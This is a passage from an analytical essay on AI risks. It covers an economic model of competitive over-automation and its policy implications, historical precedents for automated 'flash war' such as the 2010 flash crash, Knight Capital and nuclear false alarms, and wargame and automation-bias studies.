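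For example, if the wage is 1 and the AI costs 0.3, *s* is 0.7. Workers spend half their income in the sector, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages, so *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.35. If *k* is 1, the jointly best rate is 35 percent. The table compares profits with those of firms that automate nothing. Workers' income includes what displaced workers recover.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Profit gained per position | Workers' income per position |
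|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 52.5% | 0.046 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 66.5% | 0.012 | 0.53 |
| No limit | 70% | 0 | 0.51 |

Owners and workers both lose as the number of firms grows, so over-automation wastes money instead of moving it from one group to the other. The last row shows zero only because the lost demand happens to be exactly half the saving. If the lost demand were larger, firms with many rivals would end up poorer than they would be without AI, and if it were smaller, they would still gain.

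The model becomes a prisoner's dilemma when AI is only slightly cheaper than people and costs nothing to integrate. Suppose there are two firms and the AI costs 0.8, saving 0.2. A firm that automates alone gains 0.025 per position, and its rival loses 0.175. If both automate, each loses 0.15. Each firm is still better off automating, whatever the other does.

The same formulas imply that the gap between the share of work firms automate and the jointly best share can eventually disappear. In the ten-firm example, as integration gets cheaper, the gap first widens from 31.5 percentage points to about 47, at which point the firms automate everything. It then shrinks, and once *k* falls to 0.35, full automation is also the jointly best choice. From then on, owners have no reason to regret the outcome, although workers' income is at its lowest.

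### How the mechanism differs from the overview's

In the overview's comparison with looms, a clothing company has to automate because its competitors have. In the basic model in "The Layoff Trap", by contrast, a firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do. It automates 66.5 percent of its tasks whether the other nine firms automate everything or nothing. Even a perfectly reliable promise of restraint from its rivals would therefore not change how much it automates, though such a promise would be enough to stop the milder kinds of race.

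Falk and Tsoukalas reintroduce rivalry in an extension where the AI produces more per task than a worker does. A firm that automates can then take customers from firms that automate less. Suppose there are ten firms, each with sales of 1.5 times the wage per position, and the AI produces 10 percent more than a worker. The firms then automate about 79 percent of their tasks, up from 66.5 percent, and each earns about 0.036 less per position than if none had automated. Since all the firms expand together, none gains market share. The rate that is best for the firms jointly stays at 35 percent, so better AI leads them to exceed it by more.

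The harm in the model is also different. People lose income and firms lose customers, and money could repair both losses. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people might become completely reliant on AI even if society provided for everyone who lost a job. The Layoff Trap doesn't address that argument, because its model covers a single period and includes neither managers nor skills that people could lose. A monopolist never over-automates in the model, but its staff could still forget how to do the work.

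Competition may also explain less of the problem than the example suggests. The example assumes that workers spend half their income in the sector that employs them, which few real workers do. If they spent 2 percent, the gap with ten firms would fall from 31.5 percentage points to 1.3. Falk and Tsoukalas reply that looking at one sector understates the harm, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. This is a good reply, but it weakens the link with competition. A monopolist in a small industry would also ignore nearly all of the lost spending, since its former workers mostly shop elsewhere. The problem would then depend on how small a firm is compared with the whole economy, and much less on how many direct rivals it has.

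Falk and Tsoukalas predict that fragmented industries will suffer most, and they suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of banks. Falling profits across an industry during mass layoffs would support their model, since cheaper technology normally raises profits. Job cuts at individual companies such as Salesforce and Block cannot show whether the model is right, because in the model the firm that cuts jobs gains from doing so. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that displacement has not yet been large or fast enough for a proper test.

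### Objections to the model

Displaced workers may find new and better jobs. The overview quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who said in 1952 that machines would replace "more and more workers", yet the number of employed Americans has more than doubled since then. In the model, if workers recovered 120 percent of their lost wages, each layoff would add to demand, and ten firms would automate 71 percent of their tasks when 80 percent would be best for them all. Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because studies of past layoffs found large and lasting losses of earnings. But those studies followed the people who lost their jobs. Demand depends on total wages, which can still rise if other people fill the new jobs.

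Falling wages can also correct part of the problem, since cheaper workers are less worth replacing. Falk and Tsoukalas consider a case with seven firms in which the wage falls by half a percent for every percentage point of automation. The firms automate about 44 percent of their tasks, while the rate that would be best for them jointly is about 26 percent. At a fixed wage the figures would be 65 and 35 percent, so falling wages remove about two fifths of the gap. Wages would have to fall almost to the cost of the AI to close it completely, which would leave even people with jobs poor.

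The objection about falling prices is harder to answer. In the basic version, the AI does each task as well as a worker, so the industry produces the same quantity of goods however much it automates. The lost spending lowers prices, so the fall in money incomes overstates the loss in what people can buy. Falk and Tsoukalas concede this point for more productive AI, saying that their measure understates the gains to consumers. The distortion in firms' choices remains, but the total harm could be much smaller than the loss of income, or even zero.

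If owners spent half their profits in the sector, each firm would behave as if it had fewer competitors, and ten firms would automate 63.6 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent. The excess automation would disappear only if owners spent all their profits there.

The free entry of new firms doesn't help either. Low profits discourage newcomers, but any that do enter reduce each firm's share of the lost demand, so each firm takes even less account of it. It is uncertain whether AI will bring more firms into an industry. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) predicts that AI first strengthens large companies, which can afford the fixed cost of adopting it, and later helps smaller ones catch up. In the paper's model, the turning point comes when about 15 percent of firms use AI. The paper puts the current US figure at about 18 percent, so industries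 should now become less concentrated, which would increase over-automation in the Layoff Trap model.

The most serious objection is that governments and central banks can replace lost demand. The Layoff Trap model has no central bank. If a central bank fully replaced the spending that each layoff removes, *ℓ* would be zero and firms would not over-automate. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) studies this possibility in a model of a whole economy. In that model, automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners of capital, who save much of theirs. As in the Layoff Trap, each firm ignores the effect of its own automation on everyone's sales.

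In Fornaro and Wolf's numerical example, AI raises the share of income going to capital from 40 to 43 percent and raises what the economy could produce at full employment by 10 percent. If the central bank leaves the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output eventually falls by about 7 percent. If it keeps everyone employed, output rises by 10 percent, and workers' consumption drops at first but ends up higher than before. They argue that policy may determine whether AI leads to a slump or a boom.

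They also find two obstacles. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so full employment at first requires lower real wages. Because employers rarely cut the wages they pay, prices have to rise instead, and the central bank must accept some inflation. Later, weak consumer spending may mean that full employment requires an interest rate below zero, which the bank cannot set. Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, similarly said in a speech that the Fed's usual tools might not cure unemployment caused by AI without raising prices (quoted from Bloomberg in MishTalk's *Fed’s Lisa Cook Warns Fed Might Not Be Able to Counter AI*). The Bank of Canada's *AI Paradox* describes an earlier difficulty, that of telling at the time whether a weak job market reflects a lasting change in the economy or an ordinary downturn. A central bank might therefore offset the lost demand, but probably late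 and only in part.

### Over-automation without competition

Other economists have found reasons for firms to automate too much that are unrelated to lost customers. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* starts from the fact that some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose a worker earns 30 dollars an hour, could earn 20 in another job, and could be replaced by a machine that costs 25. The firm saves 5 dollars an hour by switching, but the economy loses 5 because it spends 25 on a machine to free labour worth only 20. Firms have most to gain from replacing the workers whose pay is furthest above what they could earn elsewhere, and for these workers the firm's savings also exceed the benefit to the economy by the most.

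A monopolist would do the same, so this theory does not depend on competition. Unlike the Layoff Trap, it is also supported by data. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* estimates that this kind of waste cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation in the United States between 1980 and 2016. The estimate covers earlier machines and software, and nobody knows yet whether AI will follow the same pattern.

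In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) argue that firms automate too much because they ignore the timing of workers' losses. Displaced workers lose income at once and recover part of it later, as they retrain and move to other occupations. Many cannot borrow enough to get through the years of low income, so a dollar now is worth far more to them than a dollar later. Firms ignore this difference and weigh present against future profits at the market interest rate. The model uses a single firm to represent all businesses, so it does not include rivalry between firms.

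Beraja and Zorzi conclude that even a government with no interest in equality should slow automation down while workers adjust. In their calculations for the US economy, automation takes 22 years to get halfway under the best policy, instead of 16. The policy uses a tax that starts at about 5 percent, rises to 7 percent over a decade and fades to almost nothing by year 25. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80 percent of their consumption, while other workers lose 0.19 percent and later generations lose 0.08 percent. The overall gain of 0.20 percent is useful but smaller than terms like "trap" and "arms race" suggest.

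Taxes may also encourage firms to choose machines over workers. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, argue that US firms automate tasks where machines are barely more productive than people. In recent decades, the effective tax rate has been about 25 percent on labour and about 5 percent on equipment, software and buildings. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* reports these figures but rejects the conclusion. It argues that letting firms immediately deduct the cost of investments removes a bias against investing, and that more investment eventually makes workers more productive and better paid.

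### Why the model favours a tax on automation

Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss that the task imposes on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the main example with ten firms, the tax is 0.315, almost a third of the wage. It lowers the saving from automating a task from 0.7 to 0.385, and each firm then chooses the rate that is best for the firms together, 35 percent. If the government returns the money to the firms in equal shares, they also earn the highest possible combined profit.

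The other policies fail because they do not change what a firm gains from automating one more task, or do not change it enough:

- A basic income adds the same amount to customers' spending however much firms automate, so their choices stay the same. It does protect people's living standards, though the higher profits may also attract new firms and make over-automation worse.
- A tax on profits takes the same fraction whether or not a firm automates, so the most profitable choice before the tax is still the most profitable one after it.
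- Retraining reduces the harm from each layoff. If workers recovered 60 percent of their lost wages instead of 30, the jointly best rate would rise from 35 to 50 percent and the competitive rate from 66.5 to 68. The gap would narrow from 31.5 to 18 points, but firms would automate slightly more.
- Shares for workers return some of the profits to customers. Even if workers received all the profits, ten firms would still automate 63.6 percent of their tasks.

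Voluntary agreements among firms have a different weakness, since outsiders would benefit from the members' restraint and each member would gain by leaving. If five of the ten firms acted together, they would cut their automation to 52.5 percent, while the other five stayed at 66.5 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's race model, firms can sustain restraint because each one reacts when the other speeds up. Falk and Tsoukalas doubt this would work for layoffs, because firms cannot easily see how much their rivals have automated, and a firm that has rebuilt its operations around AI is unlikely to reverse course if punished later.

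The case for the tax depends heavily on how many workers find new jobs. If displaced workers recovered all their wages, the right tax would be zero, and a tax of 0.315 would cause a loss exactly as large as the one it was meant to prevent. A tax that is too low would still help. In the ten-firm example, half the ideal rate would remove three quarters of the firms' losses, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual and ideal rates. A country that acted alone might also drive automation abroad, so Falk and Tsoukalas suggest international coordination or border charges like those for carbon emissions.

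Models with different starting points lead to different policies. Fornaro and Wolf prefer employment subsidies or cuts to labour taxes, which lower firms' costs, and therefore inflation, while supporting workers' spending. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, Atolia, Holland and Kreamer find that workers would vote for a partial basic income funded by higher taxes on capital. They want to give workers more of the gains, which a basic income can do even if it doesn't change firms' decisions. Firooz and colleagues even favour a subsidy of about 3 percent on the revenues of firms that adopt AI. Their model emphasises firms with enough market power to keep prices high and output low, and a subsidy encourages these firms to produce more.

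## The 2010 stock market crash and nuclear false alarms as precedents for flash war

No flash war has happened yet, so the case for taking the risk seriously depends on precedents. Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on two, the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the false nuclear alarm that Stanislav Petrov faced in 1983. Their overview gives each event a paragraph, but the full accounts support its argument less clearly than those summaries suggest.

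### The flash crash, minute by minute

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion, according to a joint report by the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces most of the report's summary.

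At 2:32 a mutual fund company started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that did consider price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time they took about 20 minutes. The regulators did not name the company, but many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which said it had not intentionally disrupted the markets.

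High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably the first buyers.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The selling program starts. High-frequency traders gradually build up about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41–2:44 | They sell about 2,000 of these. Trading gets heavier, so the selling program speeds up. The E-mini falls 3 percent. |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade more than 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, but add only about 200 to their holdings. The price falls another 1.7 percent. |
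| 2:45:28 | Buying orders are down to less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computers halt trading. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover. |
| 2:45–3:00 | Buyers disappear from many individual stocks, and some shares trade at a penny. |
| 2:51 | The selling program finishes. It has sold more than half of its contracts since the halt. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its level before the fall. |

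The selling program used trading volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales. But traders were reselling the same contracts to one another, and for every 10,000 contracts traded, the program's target was to sell another 900. This rule alone could not have caused a runaway fall, because each contract the program sold added one to the volume and so only 0.09 to its next target. For the selling to feed itself, each contract sold had to trigger about 11 contracts of trading, which only other traders could supply. Similarly, automatic retaliation can feed itself only if the two sides' rules together amplify attacks.

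Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange's parent company, told a Senate committee that in the final drop the price of the E-mini fell 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second. This set off a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, traders could enter, change or cancel orders for five seconds, but no trades went through. The market then reopened with an auction, as it does each morning. Five seconds is hardly long enough for a person to understand what is happening, so the fall ended because of a rule that people had written in advance.

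Human judgement played a larger part in trading individual stocks, where it made the crash worse. Many firms' programs had paused automatically when prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to restart them. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes interviews from the SEC's investigation in which traders said they could not tell whether the prices were real or a fault in their data. Many stayed out of the market. After Procter & Gamble's shares had fallen 23 percent, buyers across the whole market offered less than 25 million dollars for them before the loss reached 36 percent. That evening, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40.

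The overview by Hendrycks and colleagues is right about the crash's speed and feedback, but it introduces the crash as an example of an error in an automated system and says that the algorithms amplified "ordinary market fluctuations". The day was unusually turbulent, the sale was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year, and the program followed its instructions. The overview's figure of a trillion dollars lost is common, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *Can High-Frequency Trading Drive the Stock Market Off a Cliff?* also puts the loss at over a trillion. Most of this was a paper loss that lasted less than half an hour, but people who sold near the bottom, at prices not quite bad enough for the exchanges to cancel the trade, lost money.

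The fast traders did not malfunction either. Kirilenko and colleagues examined E-mini trades from more than 15,000 accounts and classed 16 of the accounts as high-frequency traders. The relationship between what these 16 bought and sold each second and the movement of the price was the same during the crash as on the three days before it. The 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, so they could not have absorbed 75,000. Berman says they did not directly cause the wave of selling but "did ride that wave down".

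This makes the crash a more worrying precedent, because an army that tests each of its weapons separately may find nothing wrong with any of them and still not know how they will behave against an enemy's. Deception is another risk. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with trying to move the E-mini's price by placing huge orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty the next year. Economists disagree about how much his orders contributed to the crash. An enemy would have much stronger reasons to deceive a military system than Sarao had to deceive other traders.

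### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Two years later, a single firm's software ran out of control without its competitors playing any part. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, began using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers for routing orders. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software activated an old program that Knight had not used for years. This program no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and lost over 460 million dollars.

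Knight's employees ended the episode themselves, but they first made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running the old program too. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had sent 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. Knight survived only with emergency funding, and a competitor took it over.

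Knight's loss is weak evidence for a spiral of retaliation, because the damage could grow without other firms' machines striking back. It is better evidence about the limits of human vetoes. The staff had 45 minutes and full authority over their own system, far more than a commander would have in a flash war, but they still struggled to stop the trades because they did not know what was causing them.

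### Petrov and the American false alarms

Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported five American missile launches. The computer gave the warning its highest level of confidence. Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50/50 (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*), but he reported a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. He decided in about five minutes, and more than 20 passed before he could be sure that no missiles were coming. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

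Hendrycks and colleagues write in their overview that Petrov ignored the alarm, although he reported it to his superiors as false. They also write that Soviet protocol required officers to treat such a warning as a real attack, and that a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had passed it on. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that Soviet leaders would have launched on satellite data alone. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch required confirmation from several sources, including ground radars. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who studied both countries' command systems, believed that leaders with only a couple of minutes to decide would have retaliated. American-Soviet relations were also terrible that month because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269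 people. It is unclear what would have happened, but Petrov was probably one of several obstacles to a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that an AI in control could have started a nuclear war that night. Whether it did would have depended on its instructions. A machine told to launch on any high-confidence satellite warning would have fired, but one told to wait for ground radars to confirm the attack would not. A person who thinks the odds of a real attack are even isn't a very reliable safeguard either.

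The United States had similar alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, showed a massive Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and dismissed the warning within six to eight minutes, depending on the account. By then, fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

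On 3 June 1980, displays at the Pentagon and the bomber force's headquarters showed 2 incoming missiles, then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. The number kept changing, the displays disagreed, and NORAD's sensors showed no attack, so commanders called off the alert within minutes. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both false alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip that inserted 2s in place of zeros.

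People caught all of these false alarms, and each time they had independent evidence and a few minutes to check it. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 minutes or less. A machine that compared the same sources might have found the error sooner. The alarms are therefore good evidence that warning systems need a second source of information and enough time to consult it, but weaker evidence that a human has to make the final check.

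Human judgement can also create the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships that were dropping depth charges. Vasili Arkhipov, who commanded the flotilla and happened to be aboard, talked the captain out of it. The crew was exhausted, overheated and out of radio contact, and thought a war might have started, even though no machine had given a false warning.

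### The Patriots and MonsterMind

In 2003, Patriot missiles mistakenly hit a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Nobody stopped either error in time. The crew that fired at the Tornado had about one minute to decide. Horowitz and colleagues describe people as "in the loop" in both cases, but that hardly fits the F/A-18 case, because the battery was in auto-fire mode.

In a less famous incident between the two, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked onto the plane. The pilot fired a missile at the source, which was another Patriot battery, damaging the radar but killing nobody. The battery's sensors had misidentified a friendly plane as a threat, and the plane's sensors had presented the battery's radar lock as an attack. The exchange ended after one shot, whereas a flash war would require such misunderstandings to repeat.

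The overview's example from cyberspace is MonsterMind. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described the program to the journalist James Bamford for an August 2014 article in *Wired*. He said it would search internet traffic for the beginnings of a foreign cyberattack, block the attack and automatically retaliate. Snowden objected that attackers route their traffic through computers in other countries, so someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and the United States might then strike a Russian hospital.

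Hendrycks and colleagues are more cautious and present automatic retaliation as something MonsterMind might do in the future. The public account comes from one person, and nobody outside the government has shown that the system ever retaliated. So there is no error to examine, and no way to know who could have stopped one or how much time they would have had. MonsterMind is evidence that officials considered automatic retaliation, but not that they adopted it.

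### What a flash war would need

A flash war needs four conditions to hold at once:

1. Machines on both sides can release force without a person's approval.
2. Each side's sensors read the other's response as an attack, and the machines answer strongly enough to keep the exchange going.
3. The exchange outruns any human veto.
4. Serious damage happens before anything halts it.

The table compares the precedents with these conditions.

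| Case | Machines acted without approval | Different owners' machines drove each other on | Too fast for a human veto | Serious damage before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the end | Mostly reversed |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Yes | No | No | Yes, to one firm |
| Nuclear alarms, 1979, 1980 and 1983 | No | No | No | No |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | No | No | Nearly | Two deaths |
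| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | No | Yes | One death |

No case meets all four conditions. The flash crash is the only one in which machines with different owners escalated by reacting to each other, and there a referee could undo the worst trades. The fatal errors each involved a single battery. The argument that a flash war could happen therefore combines features that have so far appeared only separately.

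Horowitz and colleagues note that there are no known cases of accidental war. Military accidents have often raised tensions, but nuclear-armed states know how badly an accident could harm them and have spent heavily to prevent one. This record is reassuring about human decision-makers, but it is much weaker evidence about machines with permission to retaliate, because states have hardly ever given machines that permission. Hendrycks and colleagues quote Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, who pointed out that deterrence reduces attacks but not accidents. Fear of retaliation can make governments careful about which systems they build, but it has no effect on a faulty program that is already running.

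### How far the comparison with markets holds

Unlike wars, markets have a common venue, a referee and trades that can be reversed. The flash crash shows how much the common venue matters. Every E-mini trade takes place on one exchange, so a single halt stopped everybody at the same moment and put nobody at a disadvantage. Stocks trade on many exchanges, and each firm and exchange paused under its own rules. Berman compares the result to a stadium in which half the crowd is standing and half is sitting. The E-mini recovered within minutes of its halt, while many stocks went on to reach their worst prices of the day. A war would be more like the stock market because no single halt would stop every side at once, but missile strikes could not be cancelled afterward, as some stock trades were that evening.

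In Foreign Policy, Scharre credits regulators with managing the risk of flash crashes by installing circuit breakers, rules that halt an automated process when it moves too far or too fast. These rules work only if they have the right trigger. The US stock market already had market-wide circuit breakers on 6 May 2010, but the crash did not trip them. The SEC then approved a rule for single stocks that stopped trading for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. That rule did not protect Knight in 2012 because it responded to a stock's price, not to the number of orders one firm was sending. Armed forces that agreed on similar limits would have to guess the right thresholds before the first accident.

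One side could stop a flash war alone by switching off its automated retaliation, provided the other side's machines only retaliate, because they would then have no new attacks to respond to. The side that stopped would have to be willing to leave the last attack unanswered and to trust that the enemy's attack was also a mistake. By contrast, when a trading firm switches off its programs in a crash, it removes a potential buyer and the price falls further.

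Physical limits also slow escalation. High-frequency traders could sell the same contracts repeatedly, but a battery can fire each missile only once and then has to reload. Troops and vehicles need time to reach each other. Separate units also have separate commanders, so a false alarm in one brigade does not automatically set off the next. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when one event directly causes another and leaves little time to intervene. Armies have usually been loosely coupled, though networks that share targets between units couple them more tightly.

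For these reasons, a ground war fits the comparison worst. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world. They think even a large swarm of autonomous weapons is unlikely to cause one soon, because of the swarm's cost and the limits on how many factories can make. They consider AI in and around nuclear weapons considerably more dangerous.

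Cyber operations fit the comparison much better. Software crosses borders in milliseconds and costs almost nothing to copy, and its victims often do not know who sent it. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released a self-spreading program called NotPetya against Ukraine. Within hours it shut down computers at companies around the world, including some in Russia, and US officials put the damage at about 10 billion dollars. NotPetya spread without any retaliation, so it resembles Knight Capital more than the flash crash. The need for access to networks would also limit a cyber spiral. Attackers often spend months getting into a network before they can damage it, and a machine without such access could not retaliate. AI that can quickly find new ways in would weaken this limit. Victims can often repair the damage, as Ukraine did when it restored power within hours of a 2015 cyberattack,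 so a cyber flash war would probably be most dangerous if it led to a physical one.

Missile defence meets two of the conditions almost by definition: crews have only seconds or minutes to respond, and some systems already fire automatically. But interceptors are aimed at incoming missiles rather than enemy territory, so a mistake usually destroys one of the other side's aircraft and leaves its automated systems no target for return fire. Fighting could still escalate rapidly if the defence also strikes the launch site, or if the enemy's sensors misidentify a salvo of interceptors as an attack.

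Scharre doubts there would be a physical flash war because travel time gives people a chance to react. That time helps a defender check an alarm, as Petrov did, but it doesn't let a state call back a ballistic missile that its machine has launched by mistake. The state could use the half hour before the missile lands to warn the other side, but it might not be believed.

### Whether automation can buy time

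Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation, used well, can process warnings sooner and deliver orders faster, which leaves leaders more of the half hour to think. It might also reduce the fear of a surprise attack, the main reason for hurrying. For example, a state that could keep nuclear-armed drones in the air for days would worry less about losing its bombers on the ground. Uncrewed aircraft have already flown for 80 hours, whereas B-2 bomber crews have flown for at most about 40.

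The Soviet Perimeter system shows how even automated retaliation might slow a crisis. According to former Soviet officers, commanders could switch it on when they feared an attack. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it checked for contact with the military's General Staff and waited between 15 minutes and an hour. It would allow a launch only if no order to halt arrived, and in most accounts officers in a bunker took the last step. Leaders who trusted such a system could wait out a warning like Petrov's, because killing them would not prevent retaliation.

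One objection to these systems is that a drone on patrol with a nuclear weapon has nobody aboard to stop it if its software fails or a hacker takes control. In 2011 the United States lost a secret RQ-170 drone that came down in Iran. A less visible problem is that warning systems may work perfectly for years of peace, which teaches leaders to trust them, but that record includes no nuclear attacks and so is little evidence of how they would perform in one. Horowitz and colleagues point to VRYAN, a Soviet program of the 1980s that used a computer model to judge the danger of an American first strike. Moscow told its spies which signs of war to look for, and their reports of such signs made its fears look justified, a cycle that a faster computer would only have sped up.

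Competition can also cancel out the time that automation saves. If a system gives leaders five extra minutes, a rival may build missiles that arrive five minutes earlier. The countries under most pressure to automate are also those for which waiting is most dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues expect states that fear losing their nuclear forces in a first strike to be more likely to accept automated launch procedures. They expect states that are confident their forces would survive, such as the United States, to see little reason to take risks with automation.

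## Experiments on escalation with people and with language models

Researchers also study escalation with wargames, exercises in which players act as governments or military staffs and respond to a simulated crisis. The players used to be people, but in recent years many have been language models. A wargame can test individual steps of the military argument, such as the claim that fast machines cause escalation, but it cannot pit two real automated forces against each other.

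Horowitz and colleagues distinguish two ways a state can escalate without meaning to. Accidental escalation is an act the state never intended, such as a strike caused by a malfunction or automatic retaliation triggered by a false alarm. Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that crosses a rival's red line without the state knowing it. This can happen when a machine works as instructed but alarms the enemy more than anyone foresaw.

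### Wargames with people

The wargame most like the overview's scenario comes from RAND, a US research organisation that does much of its work for the military. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, describes the game, in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is risky because a player who gives machines more control is less able to stop them.

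Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding an opponent's signals, especially signals that the opponent wants to de-escalate. Their game supports the claim that speed can cause escalation, but one exploratory game cannot show how often this would happen, or whether the same players would have unintentionally widened the conflict even with slower weapons.

The overview also argues that leaders will go to war more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, studied what happens after the enemy destroys one of those machines. He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams. Each team acted as a US planning staff and had 30 minutes to recommend a response after a fictional state, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's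 territory. The aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone for four teams, and for the other three it was a crewed plane whose four occupants all died.

None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike, while all three of the other teams did. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, random assignment would produce this split one time in 35.

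The discussions help explain the difference. People on the drone teams joked about the loss, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They proposed diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and shows of force. The teams that had lost a crew wanted to hit Katunian military targets, and two of them planned to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Even so, they tried to pick targets that would keep Katunian casualties low.

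Lin-Greenberg then gave a similar scenario to 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. They too favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed plane, even when the plane's pilot had survived. Russia behaved similarly in 2015. It took no visible action when Turkey shot down one of its drones in October, but when Turkey shot down a crewed jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

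These results are evidence against the idea that uncrewed weapons simply make war more likely. When people respond to a lost drone with a protest, retaliation is less likely to spiral. But the same restraint may encourage an enemy to shoot. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to attack a rival's drone when they expected no retaliation. This is consistent with RAND's finding that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones. He has since argued that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense conflicts, according to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*.

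People chose the response in all of these games. An automatic system would treat a lost drone as less serious than a lost crew only if its designers had built it to. The restraint that Lin-Greenberg found may therefore disappear in the overview's most worrying scenario, where both sides automate decisions about retaliation.

### Whether people overrule a machine's advice

Requiring a person to approve each attack is a safeguard only if that person sometimes refuses. Automation bias makes refusal less likely, while algorithm aversion makes it more likely, because people often become warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) examined both tendencies in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, who did an identification task in a national security setting with advice from an AI or a human.

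People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate their competence. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task and on how competent the AI or human adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds in armed forces, a short introductory course on AI could make officers more likely to accept a bad recommendation.

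Longer training may reduce automation bias. In May 2025, researchers ran a survey experiment of this kind with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for officers, and compared them with members of the public. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the results suggest training could reduce the bias, although the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines real accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and US Army and Navy air defences. It finds that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors, and that training, better design and better procedures can all reduce it.

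Automation bias can lead to restraint as well as escalation. An officer who trusts a warning system too much will stay calm if it reports that nothing is happening, even when a colleague sees something suspicious. The bias makes the outcome depend more on the machine, so it leads to escalation only when the machine's mistakes or recommendations push in that direction.

### Whether automated threats are easier to believe

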